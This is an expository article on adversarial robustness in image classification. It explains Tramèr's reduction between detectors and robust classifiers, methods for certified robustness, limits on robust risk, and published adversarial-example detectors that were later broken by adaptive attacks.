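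A heuristic search is dangerous in Theorem 5, which turns a classifier into a detector. The detector accepts an input if it finds no nearby input with a different label, so if the search misses one, the detector may accept an input it should have rejected. Suppose the classifier labels points on the line A below 5 and B from 5 upwards, and an attacker moves the clean input 0 to 6. A full search from 2 to 10 finds inputs labelled A, so the detector rejects 6. A heuristic search that tries only 5 and 7 finds label B both times, so the detector accepts 6 and returns the wrong label, with nothing in the output to reveal the mistake.

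The difference is that Theorem 4 needs to find a point, while Theorem 5 needs to show that none exists. Once someone has found a point, anyone can check it by running the network once, but showing that no such point exists takes a proof about the whole ball. The competition results suggest how much harder this is in practice. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then tries one round of rough bounds, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. (This somewhat overstates the difference, because some benchmarks leave out the properties that are easy to prove.)

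Heuristic searches do much worse when someone sets out to defeat them. One set of 60 problems in the competition includes counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Certificates from convex relaxations

A detector built by Theorem 5 therefore needs a certificate. The usual way to get one quickly is a convex relaxation, which replaces each ReLU's graph with a convex region that contains it. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, its graph is flat up to 0 and then rises to 1. The relaxation allows every point in the triangle whose corners are the graph's two ends and its bend at 0. When the input is 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1/2. The relaxation is less precise, but it makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve or bound it quickly.

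The relaxed network can produce every output that the real one can, plus others. If none of its outputs for inputs within the ball change the label, none of the real network's outputs do either, and we have a certificate. If some do, the test is inconclusive, because the change may depend on values that the real ReLUs never produce. These extra values accumulate through the layers, so the bounds get loose in deep networks.

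Tramèr points out that any classifier with such certificates can efficiently approximate the detector in Theorem 5 by accepting an input if the certificate succeeds and rejecting it otherwise. This detector may reject inputs that the exact search would have accepted, including clean ones, but if the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an example, the detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of that example. A slow verifier with a time limit works the same way if every timeout counts as a rejection. The CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% proved robust at 2/255 would give a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 66.04% at 4/255, although a single answer could take a quarter of an hour.

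Relaxations are much less useful for Theorem 4. They can prove that a ball contains no accepted input, but when they can't prove this, they don't produce an accepted input whose label the classifier could use.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if f gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then the label of g is constant within the ℓ2 radius

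R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The formula holds because moving x by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and if r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For a given p, the label is most fragile when the boundary of f is a plane at right angles to the movement. That plane is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. When x reaches it, half of the copies fall on the wrong side, and the label can change.

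The proof uses nothing about f except p, so the network can be any size. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so practical systems estimate it by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which improves on using the same noise level for every input, uses 10,000 samples per certificate and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If σ is 0.25 and 9,900 of the 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least about 0.9865 at that error rate, and R is about 0.55. If all 10,000 agree, R is only about 0.80, and it would rise to about 0.95 if all of 100,000 samples agreed.

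*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that a certificate from randomized smoothing can occasionally be false and takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. In the ImageNet experiments of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, every noisy copy goes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 305 million. LipNeXt belongs to a family of networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the top label leads by a margin m, and that lead shrinks by at most L per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of m/L. This guarantee is certain and needs only one pass, but the designer has to build the limit into the network.

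Smoothing with Gaussian noise also works much better for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 radius of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.5/255, and covering the standard 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. It reports certifying 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its method is also nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, but it gets this speed by calculating the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, so the certificates are only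 as trustworthy as the approximation.

Certified accuracy can also mislead when reported alone. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that a classifier that always gives the same answer has a valid certificate at every radius. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius. In the ℓ1 comparison, networks trained without noise score about 10% at almost every radius, so they may be doing little better than a classifier that ignores its input.

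### Purifying the input

Purification defences try to undo the attacker's change before classifying the image. They are the practical method most similar to the search in Theorem 4, since both replace a suspicious input with a more normal one nearby and use the new input's label. Tramèr counts denoising among the simple defences that researchers already knew to be ineffective, but newer versions use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the input to mask the attacker's change, then uses the diffusion model to remove both.

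Purification lacks what the proof of Theorem 4 relies on. No robust detector confirms that the purified image is acceptable, and nothing keeps that image within ε/2 of the input. The system also returns a label every time, so failed purifications go unnoticed.

In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, a purification method, had a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Purification involves many random steps, so the gradients an attacker needs take a lot of computation, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim averaged their attack over the randomness and computed gradients through a shortened version of the process. They measured a robust accuracy of around 50%, at least 20 percentage points lower. Randomised smoothing can use the same kind of denoiser and does provide a guarantee, but that guarantee comes from the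 classifier's votes on thousands of noisy copies of the input and would hold for any denoiser.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Chen and colleagues implemented the detector from Theorem 5 with a heuristic search. Their method, CPR, starts from an adversarially trained classifier. It labels the input, takes gradient steps to try to change the label, and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, which adds roughly ten rounds of computation to each prediction. The theorem would require a much larger radius, but the detector would then reject many clean images, so Chen and colleagues chose a radius at which CPR rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

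Since the search can miss points, they tested CPR with attacks designed to make it miss. The main attack looks for an input that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and that it still mislabels with high confidence at the point where the gradient steps end. CPR then finds no disagreement and accepts the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the better version of CPR kept a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% under their strongest combination of attacks, compared with 50.0% for the same classifier when it simply rejected low-confidence inputs. At 16/255, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%.

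On MNIST the advantage was far larger. The classifiers were trained against changes of up to 0.3, and CPR searched within a radius of 0.1. At an attack radius of 0.4, the better version of CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 90.4%, compared with 0% for the same classifier with the confidence rule.

The generalised form of Theorem 5 explains the contrast. Even an exact search rules out wrong labels only up to the classifier's robust radius plus the search radius. On MNIST this sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the radius of the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 + 1.4/255 = 9.4/255, far short of 16/255, so even an exact search would guarantee nothing at that larger radius.

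## If human vision shows that robust classifiers exist, what does a construction add?

Nobody who looks at the altered panda sees a gibbon, so human vision is already one robust classifier. Tramèr therefore calls it "rather weak" to read his theorem as showing only that a robust classifier exists. He argues that the stronger result is an explicit procedure that uses a limited set of training data and has a known robust accuracy. How much that adds depends partly on how good the other evidence is that robust classifiers exist.

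### Human vision

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, treat human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. People supply the labels that image datasets treat as correct, so human accuracy is high almost by definition. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write a little more cautiously that humans "seem to be robust classifiers with low error rate", and add that the rate is not zero.

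Human vision is the weakest evidence that robust classifiers exist, mainly because nobody knows a person's robust risk at 8/255. Measuring it would require showing them every image in a perturbation ball, which is impossible. Human vision also doesn't show that anyone could learn a robust classifier from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone. Someone who labels CIFAR-10 photographs has seen far more of the world than those images, and evolution had shaped their eyes and brain long before that.

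### Distances between classes

Measurements of the datasets are stronger evidence. If two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, their balls of radius ε don't overlap, so a classifier can label every point in both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

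| Dataset | Training image to training image | Test image to training image | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is about 54/255 apart. Balls around the training images therefore stay clear of the other classes' balls up to a radius of almost 27/255, more than three times the standard 8/255. (For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a handful of images, some of which appear twice with different labels.)

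For classes that are at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues explicitly constructed a robust classifier that doesn't need a detector. It measures the distance from the input to each class and returns the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a clean input by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than r from every other class, so the label is correct.

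But the classifier needs access to every input that belongs to each class, including images nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues measured distances in finite samples, and they acknowledge that these distances do not imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. They also assigned labels at random and found that the real labels separated the images better, which suggests that the separation is not only a result of each image having thousands of values.

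Separation only means that no image from another class lies within a certain distance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can meet that condition and still be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own. A classifier that compares new images with stored training images would misclassify it even without an attack. There is room for a robust boundary between the classes, but the distances don't show where to draw it.

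Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks could represent such a boundary by training some networks on the test images. One reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, as measured by attacks. The same training method reached only 41.75% when the training data excluded the test images.

### The least possible error when balls overlap

At larger radii some balls do overlap, and then no classifier can be perfectly robust. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to calculate the smallest robust risk that any classifier could have. Suppose the balls around a cat and a horse share a point. An attacker can turn either image into that point, so a classifier can be robust on at most one of them. With k images of each class, the calculation pairs up as many overlapping cats and horses as it can,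 using each image at most once. If it finds m pairs, every classifier fails on at least m of the 2k images, and the robust risk is at least

m / 2k.

For two equally common classes, some classifier achieves exactly this minimum. A theorem from graph theory guarantees that one can give up on just m images and have no conflicts among the rest. The classifier then assigns the ball around each remaining image that image's label.

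Suppose the numbers 0 and 8 have label A, 4 and 20 have label B, all four are equally likely, and an attacker can shift each number by up to 3. The ball around 4 runs from 1 to 7 and overlaps the balls around 0 and 8. Both conflicts involve 4, so only one pair can be formed without reusing a number, and the minimum risk is 1/4. A classifier that answers A up to 12 and B above 12 achieves this minimum, misclassifying only 4.

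Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three datasets. In ℓ∞ distance, the classes were so far apart that the limits were uninformative. In ℓ2 distance, adversarially trained networks did worse than the limit, and the gap widened as the radius grew. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5, although an attacker would need a much larger radius to make the two classes indistinguishable.

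*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification ...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more than two classes, where checking which pairs of balls overlap is no longer enough. For example, three equally likely images from three different classes may have balls that overlap in every pair but share no common point. The attacker can then make the input ambiguous between at most two labels, and a classifier that picks between those two at random is right half the time. If all three balls share a point, the attacker can always use it, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

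With ten classes there are too many such groups to calculate the exact limit, so Dai and colleagues bounded it from both sides. For the CIFAR-10 training set, they report a minimum error of 0 at ℓ2 radii of 1 and 2. The best certified models they found had errors of 0.6 and 0.8 at those radii. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because certified error counts every image without a proof as a failure. The models also had to label new images, whereas the ideal classifier is built from the images it has to label.

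### When the classes touch

The lowest possible error can be zero on a sample of images even if it isn't zero on the task as a whole. Some blurry photographs could reasonably be given either of two labels, so even the best classifier will sometimes get them wrong. Statisticians call this unavoidable error the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that it is larger under attack.

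The most rigorous results concern whole distributions, and they show that good robust classifiers do not always exist. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study tasks with two labels in which the probability of each label changes smoothly from one input to the next. They measure a classifier's excess risk, which is its robust risk minus the Bayes error. Up to a factor of two, this equals the sum of two quantities:

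- the classifier's excess error on clean inputs
- its boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within the attacker's range r of a point that the classifier labels differently

Wherever the more likely label changes, a classifier either changes its answer too, which leaves inputs near the change open to attack, or keeps the same answer and is wrong on one side even without an attack.

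Zhang and colleagues calculated the lowest excess risk that a learner with n training examples can guarantee on every task of this kind. When the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ is less than 1, it is, up to constant factors,

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

Here d is the number of values in the input, β measures how smoothly the probabilities change, and a larger α means that fewer inputs are close calls. The first term shrinks as the learner gets more data, but the second doesn't depend on n, and in the worst case it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, the second term is r^(3/4), so halving the attacker's range reduces it by only about 40%.

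This is consistent with the measured distances between photographs. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur everywhere in the space, with no empty region between the classes, whereas the image datasets appear to have such a region. We therefore have good reason to think that robust classifiers exist for small changes to benchmark photographs. But this depends on how the images are distributed, so we can't assume it for every task.

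### What the construction adds

The nearest-class classifier and the ideal classifier for overlapping balls are both explicit constructions, but they require as input the information a learner is supposed to infer from data. Tramèr's construction instead trains its detector on an ordinary training set, and its search needs no further data.

A construction also gives a specific robust accuracy to compare with existing results. Tramèr imagines a CIFAR-10 detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. By Theorem 4, the same training data would then be enough for a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. When he wrote, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached about 79% at that radius. Either the detector's developers would have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their 90% would be wrong. The theorem doesn't show which, but Tramèr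 thinks the second is more likely. Human vision gives no such reason to doubt the detector, because people's ability to recognise objects doesn't show how robust a classifier trained on 50,000 images can be.

### Why the training data matter most

Such a classifier would be unsurprising without the limit on data. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius δ, then a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2, given enough examples. For photographs the size of CIFAR-10's and δ/2 = 8/255, their guarantee needs more than 10^3700 images.

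They also describe a task that is trivial for anyone who knows the distribution but hopeless for anyone who has to learn it. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule assigns each combination of them a label of +1 or −1. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ, so it reveals the label, but only weakly.

Someone who knows the rule can write down a perfect classifier that ignores the last value, rounds the others to +1 or −1, and looks up the label. No attacker with a range below 1 can change its answer. A learner who doesn't know the rule can still label every clean input correctly by reading the sign of the last value, but an attacker can erase that value with a change of size δ. To resist this attack, the learner has to work out the rule from examples, and if the rule was chosen at random, knowing the label of one combination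 doesn't help the learner predict the others.

For 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's proof uses d = 23. There are 2^22 combinations, or about 4.2 million, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the learner can do no better than guess at random, so its average robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing labels aren't in the data.

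Theorem 4 extends this limit to detectors. If some method could use those 50,000 examples to train a detector to a robust accuracy above 50.6% at radius 2δ, the construction would turn it into a classifier that beats the limit at radius δ. So no such method exists, however long it runs. But detection is easy just below 2δ. A detector can accept an input only if its last value is exactly δ or −δ, and read the label from the sign. An attacker who can't move the last value by 2δ can't turn one into the other, so the detector never accepts a wrong label.

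### Would unlimited computing make robustness easy?

Tramèr anticipates the objection that a robust classifier with unlimited time is not very surprising, because the training images may already contain enough information and today's methods may just be too slow to extract it.

Bubeck and colleagues give this objection its best support. They list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computing, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They then prove a result that counts against the second. Suppose we have a finite list of candidate classifiers and know that at least one is robust on the task. A learner with unlimited time can test every candidate on the training examples and keep the one an attacker could fool least often. This procedure is called robust empirical risk minimisation.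 The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length only doubles the data.

This is consistent with Prach and Lampert's task, where the list of possible rules has 2^(2^22) entries and even its logarithm is in the millions. The question is whether photographs are more like that task or need only a fairly short list. If a short list is enough, existing datasets may already be sufficient, and an inefficient robust classifier should not be surprising.

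Tramèr replies that his classifier uses unlimited computing only at prediction time, to search nearby inputs, whereas a learner like Bubeck and colleagues' uses it during training, to choose among all the candidate classifiers. The search can only find labels that the detector already gives to those nearby inputs, so the detector must have learned from the training data whatever the classifier uses to recognize pandas. Even if unlimited computing during training would make robustness easy, that wouldn't imply that this kind of search does too.

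He also argues that data seem to be the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so it is hard to see what more computing would add there. The failures come on new images. Prach and Lampert's later experiments also found that extra data helped more than extra computing. Human vision supports him here too, since people recognise objects quickly, which suggests that robustness to small changes in photographs doesn't require a slow search at prediction time. (It doesn't show that finding such a fast classifier is easy, because evolution may have needed a very long search.)

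None of this is a proof, and Tramèr says he doesn't know whether allowing a classifier to be inefficient can make it more robust when the data stay fixed. He argues that nobody yet knows how to do this, so a detector that implies a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a fast one. If someone found a way to use extra computing at prediction time to gain robustness, there would be much less reason for suspicion, although the theorem would still be true.

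### Certificates by enumeration

Tramèr concedes that inefficiency helps with certified accuracy. This measure counts only images that are labelled correctly and have a certificate, and with unlimited time anyone can supply the certificates by checking every allowed perturbation of an image. The best model in Bunzel's comparison still labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack. If such checks confirmed most of these, certified accuracy at 8/255 would roughly double from the 35.49% in Kaulen's tests.

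If a certified detector implies a slow classifier whose certified accuracy is far above the record, that isn't suspicious in itself. But checking every point doesn't change a model's robust risk, because the model gives each input the same label as before. Checking can raise certified accuracy only as far as the robust accuracy the model already had.

This suggests comparing a certified detector with classifiers' best robust accuracy under attack at half the radius, rather than with the best certified accuracy. Suppose the imaginary detector's 90% at 8/255 came with valid proofs. Theorem 4 would then guarantee a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Enumerating the points around every image could not raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 79% to 90%, so the detector would still be a real breakthrough.

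## What can an inefficient classifier be used for?

We can use Tramèr's classifier in an argument without running it. If a detector would yield a classifier that we have good reason to think is impossible, or at least very unlikely, we have the same reason to doubt the detector. That reason can be a theorem about all classifiers or years of failed attempts to build a better one.

### Carrying limits over to detectors

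Some theorems limit every classifier, however slow, including the one that Theorem 4 builds from a detector. They therefore limit the detector as well.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. In the main example, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging all d cancels most of the noise. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

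Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right. They prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

at any ℓ∞ radius of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that gets 96% right can have at most 76%.

The 19% comes from an attack that lowers every weak feature of inputs with label +1 by 2η. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of clean inputs with label −1. Only the strong feature can still distinguish the two groups, and it remains +1 in 95% of attacked inputs. But the strong feature is also +1 in 5% of clean −1 inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most 1% of inputs, so even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it outputs −1 on four fifths of them. It must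 then also output −1 on four fifths of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is +1, which is 76% of all attacked inputs. In the remaining 5%, the strong feature is −1 as well, and the classifier always outputs −1. The attack therefore succeeds on 81% of inputs, and the classifier gets the other 19% right.

Now suppose a detector has 99% clean accuracy on this task. By Theorem 4, it yields a classifier with at least the same clean accuracy, and the classifier's robust accuracy at radius 2η is at least the detector's at 4η. No classifier with that clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy at 2η, so the detector can't exceed 19% at 4η. This step needs both parts of Theorem 4, because the 19% limit only applies to classifiers that are accurate on clean inputs.

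On this task, the proof gives a stronger result than the transfer does. The attacked inputs look like clean inputs from the other class, so a detector with 99% clean accuracy has to accept nearly all of them. The option to reject inputs therefore doesn't help, and the 19% limit already applies to detectors at 2η. The transfer's advantage is that it works for any such limit without anyone having to revisit the proof.

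The task also confirms that the limit moves to a larger radius, whereas Tramèr's paper says it moves to a smaller one. Suppose a detector averages the weak features and η is 10/√d. The detector returns the average's sign if the average is more than η/2 from zero, and rejects the input otherwise. At radius η, which is half the radius in the theorem, an attacker can only push the average to about zero, so the detector rejects the input and is almost never wrong.

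Tramèr points out that other limits also carry over, including results on how many training examples robustness requires. Positive results can carry over too. In a version of their paper titled *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), Palumbo and colleagues used his constructions to show that a learner needs fewer examples if it is allowed to reject inputs and can see the unlabelled test inputs in advance.

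Limits on robust classifiers that rest on computing time don't carry over to detectors. Bubeck and colleagues, among others, constructed artificial tasks on which no fast method can learn a robust classifier, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. If a fast method could learn a robust detector for one of these tasks, Theorem 4 would only turn that detector into a slow classifier, which these results allow.

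### Fourteen published detectors

No theorem rules out a CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255, so the argument has to rest on what the best classifiers have achieved. Tramèr compares this argument to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb for spotting faulty mathematical breakthroughs, which is to be wary if the method seems to give a much stronger result that the authors never mention.

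He applied this test to 14 published detectors. He chose them partly because he could convert their results into robust risk with detection. Some papers report only a single score that summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, and no useful bound follows from that. He kept papers that reported something close to robust risk, or that gave two error rates for the same threshold. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts. From these he calculated

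R_adv-det(f_det, ε) ≤ FPR + FNR + R(f_det),

where the last term is the error rate on clean inputs. Adding the rates counts some examples more than once, so a paper's real claim may be stronger than the bound suggests.

The calculation treats the attacks in each paper as the worst possible. Many of the papers tested only a few fixed attacks, and their authors might fairly answer that they never claimed to catch any others. But a detector offers little security if it catches only attacks by people who don't know about it.

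For comparison, Tramèr attacked adversarially trained classifiers at half of each detector's radius. On CIFAR-10 he used a 2021 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without external data. He ran one kind of attack on each classifier. A stronger set of attacks might have lowered the classifiers' figures, so the comparison, if anything, favours the detectors.

Most of the detectors run an input through an ordinary network and reject it if some measurement looks unusual:

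- Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the average for a class. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each value normally varies.
- Raghuram and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, combine statistical tests from several layers of the network.
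- Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann add random noise to the image and check how much the network's scores shift.
- Yu, Hu and colleagues also add noise, and they count the steps an attack needs to change the label.
- Li, Bradshaw and Sharma use a generative model, which tries to reconstruct the input under each possible label.

The table lists four more: an anomaly detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis; NIC, by Ma and Liu; a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel; and a detector by Jha and colleagues.

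| Detector | Dataset | Radius | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
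| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, all but those by Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues, the claim implies a classifier more robust than the best that Tramèr compared it with. (In a 2021 workshop version of the paper, the count was 10 of 13.) He describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all. Yu and colleagues' claim exceeds the comparison classifier by only two percentage points, and a 2017 claim by Grosse and colleagues on MNIST does so by four.

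### Two cases in detail

Miller and colleagues' results imply that their detector succeeds on at least 75% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. By Theorem 4, searching within 1.45 of each rejected image would turn the detector into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at that radius. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 30% at the same radius. If the claim were right, Miller and colleagues would have unknowingly trained a detector on ordinary data that contained enough information to more than double the record.

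Raghuram and colleagues did test their detector against an adaptive attack, which they designed for defences that compare an input's internal representation with those of its nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the underlying classifier has a clean error of 5%. Against attacks of up to 4 in ℓ2 distance, the detector missed at most 19% at a threshold that rejected at most 20% of clean images. The bound gives

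1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 0.56.

If those rates are exact, the claimed robust accuracy is between 56%, when no two errors fall on the same image, and 80%, when they overlap as much as possible. Even 56% is more than five times the 10% that the best classifier at radius 2 reached.

Their MNIST result is even harder to believe. They report that their detector misses at most 5% of attacks at a radius of 8.9, again while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. Tramèr notes that this radius is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. Within that radius, an attacker can often replace an image of a 3 with a real image of an 8. As in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the detector has to accept the 8 because it is a clean image. The adaptive attack must therefore have missed attacks that anyone with the dataset could have found.

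### What happened when people attacked the detectors

To fool a detector, an attack must make the network mislabel an input and make the detector accept it. Many attacks add the two goals into one score and follow its gradient, but they often get stuck. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack that works on one goal at a time. It reduced four recent detectors, none of them in Tramèr's survey, to 0% accuracy, and they detected none of its attacks.

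By the time Tramèr's paper came out, researchers had broken most of the 14 detectors in the survey. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke three of them. Grosse and colleagues had trained a network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more than an attack on an unprotected network.

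Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples put unusual weight on patterns that hardly vary among clean images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of MNIST pictures, which are almost always black in clean images but not in attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference. (Tramèr surveyed this detector on ImageNet, where they did not test it.)

The third target was a pair of detection methods from Feinman and colleagues. One measures how similar an input's representation is to those of training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more normal by this measure than the originals did. The other checks whether the network's output changes when random parts of the network are switched off. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack left 60% of the adversarial examples detected, so the detector would have looked fairly good if they had not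 redesigned the attack.

A detector by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, based on a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality, took even less effort to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that attacks evaded it without being designed to, as long as they made the network confident in the wrong label. Another surveyed detector, feature squeezing, compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) evaded it, even when it combined several kinds of simplification. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) also evaded it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by strengthening existing attacks.

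Lee and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their own detector, but they used it to generate "garbage images" from scratch, which doesn't test whether a small change to a real photograph can get through. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports such a test on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, less than half the radius of the surveyed claim. When the detector's threshold was set to reject 1% of clean images, attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong label succeeded 98% of the time, and attacks that accepted any wrong label succeeded every time. A different threshold would not have helped, because the attacked images scored as more normal than clean ones. In *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019), a weaker adaptive attack had already fooled this kind of detector up to 80% of the time.

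The weakness also extends to large changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images altered so heavily that they are hard to recognise, but the network still gives them their original label. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of them at first, but none once the attack took the detector into account. The attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact settings.

Tramèr and colleagues broke three more detectors. Their attack on the detector by Roth and colleagues changes the input until the network gives it nearly the same scores as a real image from another class. Any statistic calculated from the scores then looks normal. The original paper reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. This attack reduced detection to between 10% and 17%, and averaging over the detector's random noise reduced it to zero. A similar attack that matches internal features evaded Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10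 detector every time, with a perturbation of 8/255 instead of the 26/255 in the survey. Their attack on Yu and colleagues' detector reduced accuracy on ImageNet to less than 1% without being detected.

Their result for a fourth detector, by Yin and colleagues, is less clear. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they lowered the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Tramèr's survey lists a claim of 90% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.7, which they did not test.

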